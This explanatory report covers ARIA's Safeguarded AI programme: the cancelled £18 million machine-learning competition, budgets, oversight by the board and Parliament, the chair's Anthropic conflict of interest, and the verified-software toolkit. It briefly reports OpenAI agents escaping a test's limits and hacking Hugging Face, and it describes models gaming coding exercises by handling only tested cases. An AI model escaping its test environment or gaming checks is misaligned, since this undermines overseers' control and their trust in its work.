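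In its June 2025 call, ARIA wrote that it had funded "a handful of teams", but it did not name them there or in its later summary of the programme's calls. Teams without this funding could also apply for the £18 million, and until August they could submit a shorter outline for a chance to meet the directors.

The full proposal could be up to 50 pages long. ARIA allowed at most ten pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation. Applicants had to explain, among other things:

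- how they would keep the organisation's charitable purpose from changing later
- how the board would choose and replace its members
- what would stop the need for money and computing power from weakening the board's control
- how they would prevent the theft of AI models and important algorithms
- how they would decide whether to publish a result, license it or keep it secret
- how they would cooperate with other countries and avoid encouraging a race.

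ARIA admitted that it did not know the best governance structure and asked applicants to work it out. It kept the right to share the general ideas in one team's governance plan with the others. Teams in the sociotechnical area could look for weaknesses in the winner's governance rules, for instance by simulating a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model.

Applicants needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million if the applicant won ARIA's award. The promises would show that someone else believed in the plan, and the money would make the organisation less dependent on ARIA. But a new team had to persuade donors to back an organisation that did not yet exist while still competing for ARIA's grant.

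The technical questions were shorter, but one was difficult. Applicants had to propose measures of progress for each of the four tasks, then predict how much those measures would improve through their own work and how much through general advances in AI. There would be little reason to spend £18 million on the work if most of the improvement was going to come from AI companies anyway.

ARIA warned that it might fund nobody if no proposal was convincing enough. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and ARIA cancelled the competition in November without choosing a winner.

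### Who would own the results

ARIA set different intellectual-property rules for each area. Everything from the theory and platform projects had to be open. Grantees had to publish their written work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, and release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 open-source licences, so that users could choose either. If they patented something, they had to promise not to use the patent aggressively. The sociotechnical projects had similar rules.

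ARIA wanted ideas to spread quickly, and it wanted rivals to trust the tools they used to check each other's AI systems. A government is more likely to trust a proof checker if its own experts can inspect the code.

The machine-learning organisation would work in a secure environment, with strict measures against leaks. ARIA did not set ownership rules for the organisation's inventions but asked applicants to propose some, including a way to stop a spin-off company from taking the technology away from the charity. The organisation would have to review each request for access to its models and could refuse it, so even teams in the applications area would have depended on its approval.

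Companies in the applications area could keep what they made. ARIA asked only for a licence to use their data in the programme's non-commercial research, and promised to keep confidential details of their operations within the programme unless they agreed to release them. A power company, for example, might not take part if a competitor could see how it ran its network.

The three sets of rules fit the plan well but would have been awkward to combine. A specification for a real power grid could be confidential even though it was written in an open language and checked with open software. Outsiders could confirm that the checker worked, but they could not tell what the proof guaranteed without seeing the specification.

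### What happened to the £59 million

Cancelling the main machine-learning award freed £18 million, and dropping the second applications phase in 2026 freed at least another £8.2 million. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's page.

The five calls that went ahead had a combined budget of £27.5 million, and the cybersecurity projects bring the total to £49.5 million. If ARIA spends what it planned on the second phases for theory and sociotechnical work, the total will reach £52.4 million, leaving £6.6 million. Some of this may go to extensions that ARIA was considering for a few applications teams, or to further cybersecurity projects, for which it later invited more proposals.

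All these figures are budgets, and the amounts ARIA pays may differ. Its project lists give the leaders and institutions but not the size of each award, so they do not show whether the 22 theory projects shared the original £3.5 million or ARIA added money for the extra teams.

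## Why was the plan changed, and who oversees such changes?

By autumn 2025, Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant for the £18 million machine-learning award. ARIA had intended the money for a new organisation that would adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper workflow, but he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. He described what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November.

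### How ARIA stopped the competition

Dalrymple mentioned his doubts to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised they could abandon the process so late, but he quickly agreed. They then called Gur, the chief executive, who told them to go ahead.

Dalrymple did not mention a formal review, a written case or outside advice. He praised ARIA for letting directors change course "before the picture is complete".

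The timing is a little unclear. The published deadline for applications was 1 October 2025. Dalrymple recalled that the idea came up shortly before applications closed, but ARIA did not announce the cancellation until 28 November. Either ARIA took about two months to make the decision public, or it had moved the deadline. Either way, applicants had probably done most of the work on their proposals before the cancellation.

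ARIA said it still believed in the programme's vision but now expected to achieve more by improving the tools than by paying for specialised AI to use them. If frontier models improve without public money, a good modelling language and a fast proof checker are the scarce parts, and they become more useful with each new model.

Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would use the tools to train their models. A company can ask a model to write a program with a proof that it works, and reward the model only when the checker accepts the proof. Cheating is harder than in ordinary coding exercises, where a model can pass by handling only the tested cases. A model trained this way should also be better at using ARIA's tools.

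### How fast AI was improving

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had also exceeded expectations.

METR gives AI models software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a METR paper that ARIA cited, reported in March 2025 that the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

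At that rate, the best model would have had a horizon of just under an hour and a half in August 2025 and about two hours in November. METR estimated about two and a quarter hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, and two hours and 40 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, so one result above the trend would mean little, but Dalrymple said he was responding to the last four or five models together.

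In January 2026 METR published a revised version of the test, which Ammann cited in the 2026 thesis. METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every four months or slightly more since 2023. If that rate held, a horizon of two hours and 40 minutes in November 2025 would reach about 20 hours by December 2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ammann gave the example of a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

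Ammann also cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch found in late 2025 that the best models' scores had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The faster progress began about two months after Dalrymple published his thesis in February 2024.

Neither measure covers all the work the cancelled organisation was supposed to do, which included writing world models and training controllers. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which is closest to the proof-writing part of that work.

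A 50% success rate is also more useful for proofs than for most other work, because the checker will reject the failures. If a model has an even chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, ten attempts will produce at least one proof about 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail every time by misinterpreting the problem, but the checker still makes it safe to keep trying. The checker can't catch mistakes in a world model, though, so if a model got half of its world models wrong, human reviewers would have many mistakes to find.

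Dalrymple's forecast therefore looks strongest for software and proofs, where AI systems have improved greatly. It is much less certain that general-purpose models can write a sound model of a power grid or train a controller that comes with a proof. The programme may never show whether they can, because ARIA soon dropped the next stage of that work too.

### The hypothesis that failed

In early 2026, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the applications work, which would have given at least £8.2 million to the most promising pilot projects on physical systems such as supply chains. The existing pilots could still finish as planned, and ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. It did not suggest that the pilots had gone badly.

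ARIA said it changed the plan because AI progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". *Dual-use* technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that can find security holes in software can help an engineer fix them or a criminal break in.

ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to the *chat API*, the interface through which customers can send a general-purpose model almost any request. Under Dalrymple's plan, customers would receive a finished system for one job, with a proof that it met its specification. If developers had kept their most dangerous models from the public, this could have let them sell the benefits of those models without the danger. But if anyone can use such a model directly, giving grid operators a safer interface does little to stop somebody else from misusing the model.

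ARIA did not say which models had disproved the hypothesis, whose wording ("might not") is too vague to test clearly. Leading developers still withhold some of their strongest models. But the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones, so withholding a model does more to delay wide access to its abilities than to prevent it.

In November, Dalrymple had given a further reason for the turn towards cybersecurity. He thought AI would change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and researchers can test and improve software much faster than they can a power grid. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

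In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of the applications call because a success would not have changed anyone's mind. By 2026, it cared more about how urgently people needed such software.

### A new director

Ammann was appointed soon afterwards. ARIA said Dalrymple had decided to become technical adviser after launching the programme and laying its technical foundations, but gave no more specific reason. He had publicly lowered his estimate of the risk from AI in January, but ARIA did not connect this to his change of role.

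ARIA presented the change as a continuation. It said Ammann had "effectively been running" the programme alongside Dalrymple, and it assured the tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. This was good for the teams, who had planned their work around those contracts. Ammann, the new director, had taken part in the original plan and in the conversation that ended the machine-learning competition, so she did not bring an outsider's fresh view to the programme.

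In her May 2026 thesis, she wrote that the plan was rewritten because AI had progressed faster than expected and because an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She wrote that the faster progress had led ARIA to move the £18 million from machine learning to the tooling area.

The extra £18 million for tooling is hard to reconcile with the programme's other figures. ARIA had already planned to spend £24 million on tooling, so the addition would bring tooling to £42 million. The cybersecurity projects cost £22 million, the first applications phase £5.4 million and the machine-learning proposals up to £1 million. Together these total about £70 million, but ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59 million programme. ARIA may have moved some of the £18 million again to pay for cybersecurity, spent less on tooling than it first planned, or increased the total budget.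 Outsiders can't tell which, because ARIA does not publish the size of each award.

### Was this good management or a failed forecast?

ARIA's leaders present the change as a success for the agency's way of working. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), Clifford wrote that the agency had made "bold revisions" to its AI programmes to keep up with the technology. He described the freedom to stop projects and redirect funding as the essence of good stewardship.

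The figures partly support him. ARIA had offered only £1 million of the £19 million machine-learning budget when it stopped, so it kept at least £18 million. Many funders would have found it easier to make the award than to explain why they hadn't. ARIA also had no need to spend the money quickly. It spent £31.7 million less than its authorised limit in 2025–26, and says it does not try to use the whole amount.

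Stopping early may also have been kinder to the applicants than letting them finish. If there were five equally strong teams and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that nobody would win, he would have put each team's chance below 10%. Another few weeks of work on a 50-page proposal would not have been worth much at those odds.

ARIA arguably should have foreseen this before it invited applications. METR published its trend in March 2025, and ARIA opened its first machine-learning call on 2 April. It opened the main call on 25 June and announced the cancellation five months later. Dalrymple said in November that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had surprised him, so some of those surprises must have come before the main call opened.

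ARIA had identified the risk and asked applicants to predict how much progress would come from their own work and how much from general advances in AI. It stopped the competition over this question, but by Dalrymple's account it did so before all the applications were in, so it did not have everyone's answers. A good proposal might have identified a task that general-purpose models would still do badly in 2027, but reviewers never got to judge whether any had.

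ARIA at least partly compensated the applicants it funded. If five teams each had one or two people working full-time for three and a half months, the proposals took between 17 and 35 person-months of skilled labour. Teams without ARIA's money paid for the work themselves. Applicants also had to persuade other funders to promise at least £3.6 million, and may have used up goodwill they would need for their next project.

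These are estimates based on the terms of the calls. In his interview, Dalrymple describes the decision from the funder's side and does not say how many teams were still competing, how they learned of it, or whether ARIA compensated those who had worked without pay. An applicant could reasonably give a less favourable account of the decision.

Cancelling the applications phase probably did less harm to its teams. ARIA had expected only two to four of about ten pilot teams to advance, so most would have finished after the first phase anyway. But some teams had spent a year learning what their customers needed, partly in the hope of building a product in the second phase.

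On balance, ARIA was right to stop in the autumn, but its decision to open the main call in June is harder to defend. It was reasonable to wait for several surprising models before abandoning an £18 million plan, because one or two might have reflected only a temporary jump. But ARIA could have waited a few months before opening the call, or told applicants that the faster progress had put the whole award in doubt. It did warn that it might fund nobody if no proposal was convincing enough, but applicants could not have guessed from this that the director might stop believing in the award itself.

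The decision also depended on luck. Dalrymple didn't know he could stop the competition until Rowstron suggested it, and Rowstron had joined ARIA only in June 2025. ARIA says in its annual report that it has since "embedded" yearly reviews of whether each programme is still relevant. If ARIA had held such a review before the main call opened, it might have raised the same question when applicants had done much less work.

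### Who could have objected?

Gur had the authority to approve the cancellation. As chief executive he was also ARIA's *accounting officer*, the person who answers to Parliament for whether a public body spends its money properly and gets good value. The board, the government department responsible for ARIA, the public auditors and MPs could have questioned the decision.

The board is ARIA's main internal check. Its members agree the yearly plan, decide how much risk ARIA should take and challenge the chief executive. It held four regular meetings in 2025–26. Two of the people who agreed to stop the competition, Gur and Rowstron, were themselves on the board. The outside members had a majority and could have objected, but ARIA has not said whether they discussed the cancellation beforehand. Its summary of the board's year lists programme updates and budgets among the topics but doesn't name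 any programme.

In 2025–26, ARIA's managers added to their list of main risks the danger that the agency would choose programmes without enough challenge, and gave Rowstron's appointment as part of the solution. His question to Dalrymple was the kind of challenge they wanted. They also added the danger of managing programmes "too passively", as they might have done by letting the competition run on. The list does not include the danger of changing programmes too hastily.

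The new direction was also likely to appeal to ARIA's next chief executive, Kathleen Fisher. ARIA had already named her to the post when Dalrymple argued for verified software in November, citing the military programme she had created at DARPA. Fisher is unusually well qualified to judge such work, but she had built her reputation on it, so she was unlikely to question whether ARIA should be doing something else. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and Dalrymple does not suggest in his interview that she influenced it.

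### What the government can do

DSIT, the science department, was responsible for ARIA until the government closed the department in July 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade then took over. Under DSIT and ARIA's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA, "not ministers", chooses its programmes, and people with relevant technical expertise decide which projects to fund. In a separate agreement with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the UK Government promised not to direct ARIA's funding through legislation or any other means.

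Officials can still question ARIA. They have a right to see its records and speak to its staff, they receive spending figures every month, and they can raise a concern with the board and require an explanation. A senior official from the department observed three of the four board meetings in 2025–26. The Secretary of State and the senior official responsible for science should each meet ARIA's chair at least twice a year to discuss its performance.

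They have much less power to stop a decision they dislike. Public bodies normally need approval for "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, but under the agreement, ARIA's investments in novel or contentious research should not count as such. The Treasury also approved ARIA's first multi-year budget on the basis of a single business case, so Dalrymple did not need to write another when he changed the plan. An official could have asked why £18 million was moving from one area to another, but could not have ordered ARIA to make the machine-learning award on the grounds that it seemed more useful.

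A formal review of ARIA is not due until 2032, more than four years after the programme should end. The department can review it sooner, but only with ARIA's agreement and a reason that respects its independence. The framework agreement was due for an update by January 2026, but ARIA's annual report, published that July, still referred to the version from February 2023.

People outside government could also ask the department what its officials knew about the cancellation. Unlike ARIA, the department has to answer freedom-of-information requests, and it may release what it holds about ARIA. A request will produce only what officials already have, because ARIA doesn't have to give the department information just to help it answer.

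### What Parliament and its auditors can do

The National Audit Office examines ARIA's accounts each year on behalf of the Comptroller and Auditor General, and ARIA reported a clean result for 2025–26. This audit checks whether the accounts are in order, not whether the research was a good idea. The Comptroller can also investigate whether ARIA gets value for money, and can obtain documents from the organisations it funds. Such an investigation could examine the cost to applicants or find out where the £18 million went.

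MPs received very little detail about the change. In its account of the year to Parliament, ARIA described it as "pivoting elements of our Safeguarded AI programme" to strengthen its tools and technical foundations. The sentence gives no amount and doesn't mention that ARIA had cancelled a competition. To learn about the £18 million, an MP would have had to find Dalrymple's interview or read the new thesis.

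Two parliamentary committees could ask about the change. The Public Accounts Committee can summon ARIA's chief executive to explain how the agency uses public money. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Chi Onwurah, can question ministers about research policy and publish their replies.

The second committee's position became less certain when DSIT closed. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the Commons planned to create a new business and science committee to monitor the department now responsible for ARIA. Onwurah's committee would remain formally responsible only for the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. If the plan went ahead, the MPs with the most experience of questioning ARIA would no longer be formally responsible for doing so.

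Almost all of this oversight happens after decisions are made. In November 2025, only Gur, who had approved Dalrymple's decision, and the board could easily have reversed it. Parliament intended ARIA to work roughly like this, because ministers and officials are poorly placed to judge which AI research will succeed.

The arrangement is easier to defend when ARIA stops work than when it starts work. If ARIA wrongly cancels a competition, it still has the money and can open another, but wrongly committing the money to a different field is a more expensive mistake. However, Ammann published her reasons before ARIA chose the cybersecurity projects, and teams had to compete for the funding, so the move into cybersecurity was more open than the cancellation.

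### The chair's job at Anthropic

MPs did intervene successfully in September 2026, but over ARIA's chair rather than its research. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister and the main author of the government's AI strategy, had chaired ARIA since 2022. A year before MPs intervened, the government had reappointed him until 2030. He then took a full-time job at Anthropic and planned to keep both roles, as Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role at Anthropic* reported.

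The science minister, Chris McDonald, later gave MPs most of the dates. In a letter to Onwurah, McDonald (2026) explained how officials had cleared the arrangement:

- 31 July: officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic.
- August: the department agrees that he can stay as chair if he keeps out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and does not use ARIA's information to help the company.
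- 2 September: the new job becomes public.
- 4 September: Onwurah writes to the government about it.
- 6 September: Clifford decides to resign, and announces it the next day.
- 18 September: McDonald replies to Onwurah and confirms that Clifford will stay until 6 November while the department looks for a successor.

Officials made their assessment during a government reorganisation. In early August, MPs were already warning that "vital issues" were going unaddressed after DSIT closed, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). McDonald did not suggest that this had affected the decision, which officials made with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant.

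Clifford's new job was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. Onwurah called it a "global lobbying role" in her letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She thought it created a clear conflict of interest because so much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding the person from certain decisions.

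Clifford said he was leaving so that his new job would not distract from ARIA's work. Stan noted that the *Guardian* reported instead that senior MPs had forced him out. The arrangement, which officials had spent part of August negotiating, ended five days after it became public. Onwurah still said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

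McDonald answered some of them in his reply. He described the safeguards in detail and said he had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts. But he did not say when a conflict would be too serious for safeguards to work.

### Why it matters for Safeguarded AI

Since November 2025, part of the programme's strategy has been to get frontier AI companies to use its tools. Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to benefit. If Anthropic trained Claude on problems from ARIA's toolkit, the model might become better at writing secure software, which Anthropic could sell. With Clifford as chair, a senior Anthropic employee would have led the board overseeing the toolkit's development.

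The danger is reduced because the tools are open source, so anyone could use them, including Anthropic's rivals. But a company could still gain from knowing early what the tools would do, or from steering them towards problems that suited its own models. The cybersecurity projects may also show which kinds of software AI can already verify, which would be valuable to a company that sells AI for programming.

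The safeguards might not have covered a decision to spend more on open tools. For his last two months, Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a "disproportionate" benefit. Such spending would help every AI company, so he could have argued that Anthropic's benefit was not disproportionate and taken part. He would clearly have had to stay out of any decision about a partnership between ARIA and Anthropic.

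The government ruled out any new partnership between the two until he left. This protected ARIA's independence, but it also meant that the Safeguarded AI team would have had to wait if it had wanted to agree a formal trial of its tools with Anthropic that autumn.

Nothing in ARIA's accounts of the programme or the letters between Onwurah and the government links Clifford to any decision about Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple named the people who agreed to stop the machine-learning competition, and Clifford was not among them. Officials learned of Clifford's plan to join Anthropic eight months after ARIA announced the cancellation and more than two months after Ammann published the new thesis. Clifford praised ARIA's changes to its AI programmes in his annual letter but did not claim to have made them.

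Others at ARIA also had ties to a leading AI company. ARIA's *Our team* page lists Max Jaderberg, a board member who is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, is one of ARIA's outside advisers. DeepMind is also an unpaid partner that gives ARIA's researchers access to AI tools and help using them.

Those ties are weaker than Clifford's was. Jaderberg works for a sister company of DeepMind, not DeepMind itself, and advisers don't vote on the board. A chair has more influence than either, because the chair sets the board's priorities, proposes the chief executive and normally speaks to ministers on its behalf. ARIA wants advice from people who understand frontier AI, and many of them work for the companies that build it. Board members must declare their interests, which ARIA publishes, so outsiders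 can at least see where conflicts might arise.

Onwurah's letter also shows what attracts MPs' attention. Half of her questions were about AI safety and an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked about ARIA's chair but did not mention the agency's £59 million AI safety programme, which had by then lost its machine-learning area, changed its director and adopted a different goal. A non-specialist can easily recognise an apparent conflict of interest, but needs much more technical knowledge to ask whether frontier models can do the work that ARIA decided not to fund.

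ARIA did not seem to have a permanent successor to Clifford in early December 2026. Its website no longer listed him and named no one as chair. It described a board with seven outside members but showed only six.

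## What is the programme building now?

The programme is building tools that should let many AI agents write and prove software together while a few people check what is being proved. Ammann's starting point in the 2026 thesis is that these agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and nobody can check it that quickly.

If checking doesn't catch up, she expects some faulty software to go into use and cause security failures, and some useful AI to go unused because organisations can't tell whether to trust it. Her answer is an open-source toolkit that combines a common language for models, a database for programs and proofs, methods for finding certificates, and interfaces for the people in charge. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for the toolkit.

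### A common language for models

Dalrymple had already asked for one language that could express many kinds of model. Ammann keeps that goal and applies it to software, computer chips and scientific models as well as power grids. She wants the same language to describe a program, which moves in separate steps, and the temperature of the chip it runs on, which changes smoothly and partly at random. Her only general restriction is that a system's possible states be *σ-compact*, which roughly means an endless list of manageable pieces covers them all. For example, the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover every possible temperature.

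She bets on category theory as the foundation because many notations engineers already use have the same basic form. Circuit diagrams, graphs and the trees that a compiler builds from a program all consist of objects linked according to rules. If the language treats them all as diagrams, one set of definitions can describe how each kind of system fits together.

The hope is that proofs will then fit together too. Suppose one team proves that the part of a firewall that reads incoming data passes on only messages of up to 1,500 bytes. Another team proves that the part that applies the rules is safe for any message up to 2,000 bytes. The two parts are then safe when joined, without anyone having to study the whole firewall again. If the limits were swapped, the first part could pass on messages longer than the second had been proven safe for, and the tools should reject the connection.

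Category theory does not make every property combine this neatly. Two controllers can each be stable alone but unstable when connected, because each reacts to the other's corrections. Theorems are still needed to establish when a property of the parts carries over to the whole, and the theory teams are supposed to deliver a library of them.

Ammann writes that the most ambitious version of the language would resemble Codd's relational model of databases. Before Codd, programmers often had to know how a database arranged its records and write out a path to each one, so a program could break when the arrangement changed. He proposed treating data as tables and using a few operations to turn tables into other tables. Users could state what they wanted and let the software find it. Because every result was another table, they could also build complicated queries out of simple ones. An equivalent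 for models would let an agent ask whether any single failure could cut off a hospital, without knowing whether the model consisted of equations or computer code.

The comparison is useful but too favourable. A query built from Codd's basic operations on finite tables always finishes. But no procedure can answer every question about what a program will do, so a query language for models will sometimes have to return "don't know". Tables are also much easier to learn than category theory, although this matters less if AI agents are the heaviest users, as Ammann expects.

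### A database that rejects unproved changes

Programmers usually keep software in text files and merge changes by comparing lines. Ammann would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead. Each function would have links to the functions it uses and the theorems that depend on it, so an agent could look up everything its edit might affect.

Ordinary databases already reject some changes, as when a bank's database refuses to record a payment from an account that doesn't exist. In the new database, a rule could be any mathematical claim that the language can express, and an agent would have to supply a proof before saving a change. Every theorem in the database would then be true, as long as the proof checker and its basic axioms were sound.

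Existing proof tools are designed for human users, who can wait a few minutes for a result. If a project has 100,000 theorems and each takes a tenth of a second to check, checking them all takes nearly three hours. That is too slow when hundreds of agents are making changes every minute. If the database can identify the 50 theorems an edit affects, checking only those takes five seconds. Ammann also wants the checker to run many checks at once, close to the AI model that writes the proofs.

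Each agent would work on its own copy and share changes later, so none would have to wait for the others. The database would keep failed attempts as well as successful ones, so reviewers could see why an agent chose one design over another.

### Learned certificates

The danger score in the substation example was a certificate for a physical system. Programs can have similar certificates. To prove that a firewall always finishes reading a message, an engineer can use the number of unread bytes as a score. If the score falls by at least one at every step and can't go below zero, the firewall will finish reading a 1,500-byte message in at most 1,500 steps.

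That score is obvious, but a program with dozens of processes running at once may need a neural certificate, whose score comes from a trained network. As in counterexample-guided training, a verifier searches for steps where the score doesn't fall, and any it finds become new training examples. If the verifier proves that no such steps exist, the certificate is valid, even if the network produced bad scores during training. Ammann wants the database to store certificates next to the models they describe and to feed counterexamples from failed certificates into the next search.

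She writes that such certificates are far easier to check than to find. Checking can still take a lot of computation, because the verifier has to consider every state the program could reach. The verifier may also be a large program with bugs of its own. To guard against such bugs, some automatic solvers write out a proof of their answer for a small checker to confirm. The thesis lists two formats for these proofs among the certificates the language should support.

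### The work left for people

If machines check the proofs, people can concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. Whether a small team can keep up depends on how often these change. Suppose 200 agents each make 50 changes a day. If one change in 1,000 alters a specification or an assumption, people have ten to review each day. If one in 50 does, they have 200 and will probably start approving them without much thought.

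Ammann wants interfaces that pick out the decisions people need to make and help them judge the consequences. An auditor might see a rule as both a formula and a diagram, along with unusual cases where it gives a surprising result. Other tools would help experts put unwritten knowledge into words, or combine what several people know.

The evidence that this works comes mostly from studies of small problems, such as Lahiri's, in which programmers chose between two outputs. Relying on AI to explain what AI has written is also risky, since a misleading summary could get a bad specification approved. Concrete examples are safer than summaries because software can confirm that the specification permits the case shown.

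### One change to a firewall

The verified firewall that Dalrymple described to ARIA would protect signals that once travelled over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. Imagine one at a waterworks, where it forwards commands to the pumps. Its specification includes this rule:

> The firewall forwards a command only if the sender is on the list of approved devices at that moment.

Looking up the list takes time, so an AI agent tries to speed up the firewall by adding a cache that stores each sender for an hour after a successful check. During that hour, the firewall forwards the sender's commands without looking at the list again.

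The agent makes this edit in its own copy. The database shows that the rule about approved devices depends on the edited function, but the proof that the firewall finishes reading every message does not. The agent therefore needs a new proof of the rule before it can save the edit to the shared version.

The obvious method is to prove that everyone in the memory is always on the list. This is true at the start, when the memory is empty, so the agent only has to show that no operation can make it false:

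| Operation | What it does | Is everyone in the memory still on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a device | Adds it to the list | Yes |
| Check a sender | Adds it to the memory only if it is on the list | Yes |
| Let a sender expire | Deletes it from the memory | Yes |
| Remove a device | Deletes it from the list | Not if the device is in the memory |

The proof fails at the last operation, and the verifier returns a counterexample in which an engineer's laptop passes the check at 9:00. A thief takes it, and the waterworks removes it from the list at 9:10. At 9:11 the firewall still forwards the thief's command to the pumps. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because a tester would have to think of removing a device soon after it had sent something.

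If the agent submits a faulty proof anyway, the checker rejects it and the shared version doesn't change. The agent then changes the removal operation so that it deletes the device from the memory as well as the list. Every operation now passes, the checker accepts the proof, and the database saves the new code and its proof together.

This is enough if the firewall does one thing at a time. If it runs on several processors, one of them could find the laptop on the list just before the removal and add it to the memory just after, giving the thief access for another hour. The agent would have to make each operation impossible to interrupt, and prove the rule for every order in which the processors might act. Such proofs are much harder, so Ammann lists programs with many simultaneous processes among the later targets.

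Meanwhile, a second agent worked on a copy of the old firewall. It added a command that removes all of a contractor's devices from the list at once. Its proof was valid because the old firewall had no memory to clear. The two agents edited different lines, so ordinary version-control software might well merge their work without a warning. But in the merged program, the contractor's devices could stay in the memory after they were removed from the list. The database would reject the merge and report which rule it broke.

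The first agent could also have weakened the rule so that a sender only had to have been on the list within the past hour. The proof for its original edit would then have been valid, and the checker would have accepted it. A person therefore has to approve any change to the rule. A good interface would show them that this change would let a thief operate the pumps for up to an hour after the waterworks had removed the stolen laptop from the list.

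The waterworks also needs to know that the proof applies to the program it has installed. A compiler can introduce an error when it translates correct source code for the processor. Ammann wants teams to extend their proofs to the compiled program and eventually to the hardware. For many processors, somebody would first have to write a formal description, because the only official description is a manual of several hundred pages that engineers can interpret in different ways.

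### What HACMS achieved, and what it cost

Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS, the DARPA programme that Fisher created, as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. HACMS ran from 2012 to 2017, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter in which Ammann invited applications for the cybersecurity work.

The researchers built software for vehicles, including small drones and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They used seL4, a verified *microkernel*, on the helicopter. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may use. seL4's developers had proved that its code matched its specification and that it kept programs from interfering with one another. The engineers could therefore leave some unverified software on the same computer, as long as seL4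 isolated it from the flight controls.

According to seL4's developers, the helicopter made a test flight over Arizona in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer. The attack compromised some unverified subsystems, but the verified kernel stopped the damage from spreading and affecting the safety of the flight.

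This is good evidence that proof can contain an attack on a real machine, but weaker evidence that nobody could have broken in. The attackers had limited time, and a failed attack, like a passed test, doesn't rule out other weaknesses. The researchers also chose a favourable place to use proof, because a microkernel is small, has a clear job, and has many other programs depending on it.

Formal verification still took a lot of work. Ammann estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because effort has tended to grow faster than program size. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

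AI is already reducing this cost. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Models have improved a lot since then. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and Ammann acknowledged in SoTA Letters that writing them for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

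She also described a project in which the team behind Lean had a general-purpose AI translate zlib, a widely used program for compressing files. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This is an impressive result about a real program, but the same theorem would hold for a program that copied every file without making it any smaller, which illustrates the problem with specifications.

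### Eight-week sprints against a red team

On 20 May 2026, Ammann opened a £20 million call for teams to build verified security software with AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security holes in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model found a 27-year-old hole in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security.

Ammann thinks attackers still have an advantage when defenders use the same models to find and fix holes. A defender has to fix every hole and install each fix without interrupting a working system, while an attacker may need only one. A proof that rules out a whole class of errors leaves no holes of that kind to find. She concludes that defenders should ultimately have the advantage against purely digital attacks, which work only by sending data to a computer.

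Her argument leaves out stolen passwords, badly configured systems, tampered software updates and attacks on physical hardware. She estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, and that a robust defence against them would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. That figure relies on a 2019 European Commission estimate and assumes that the defence works everywhere. Eight projects could deliver only a small part of that value, though even a tiny part would repay £20 million.

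The call offered two kinds of funding:

| | Blue Teams | Red Team |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Build and verify software | Attack every Blue Team's work |
| Awards planned | 3–6 | 1 |
| Budget for each | £2.5m–£3.5m | £2m–£3m |
| Agreement | Research grant or contract | Commercial service contract |

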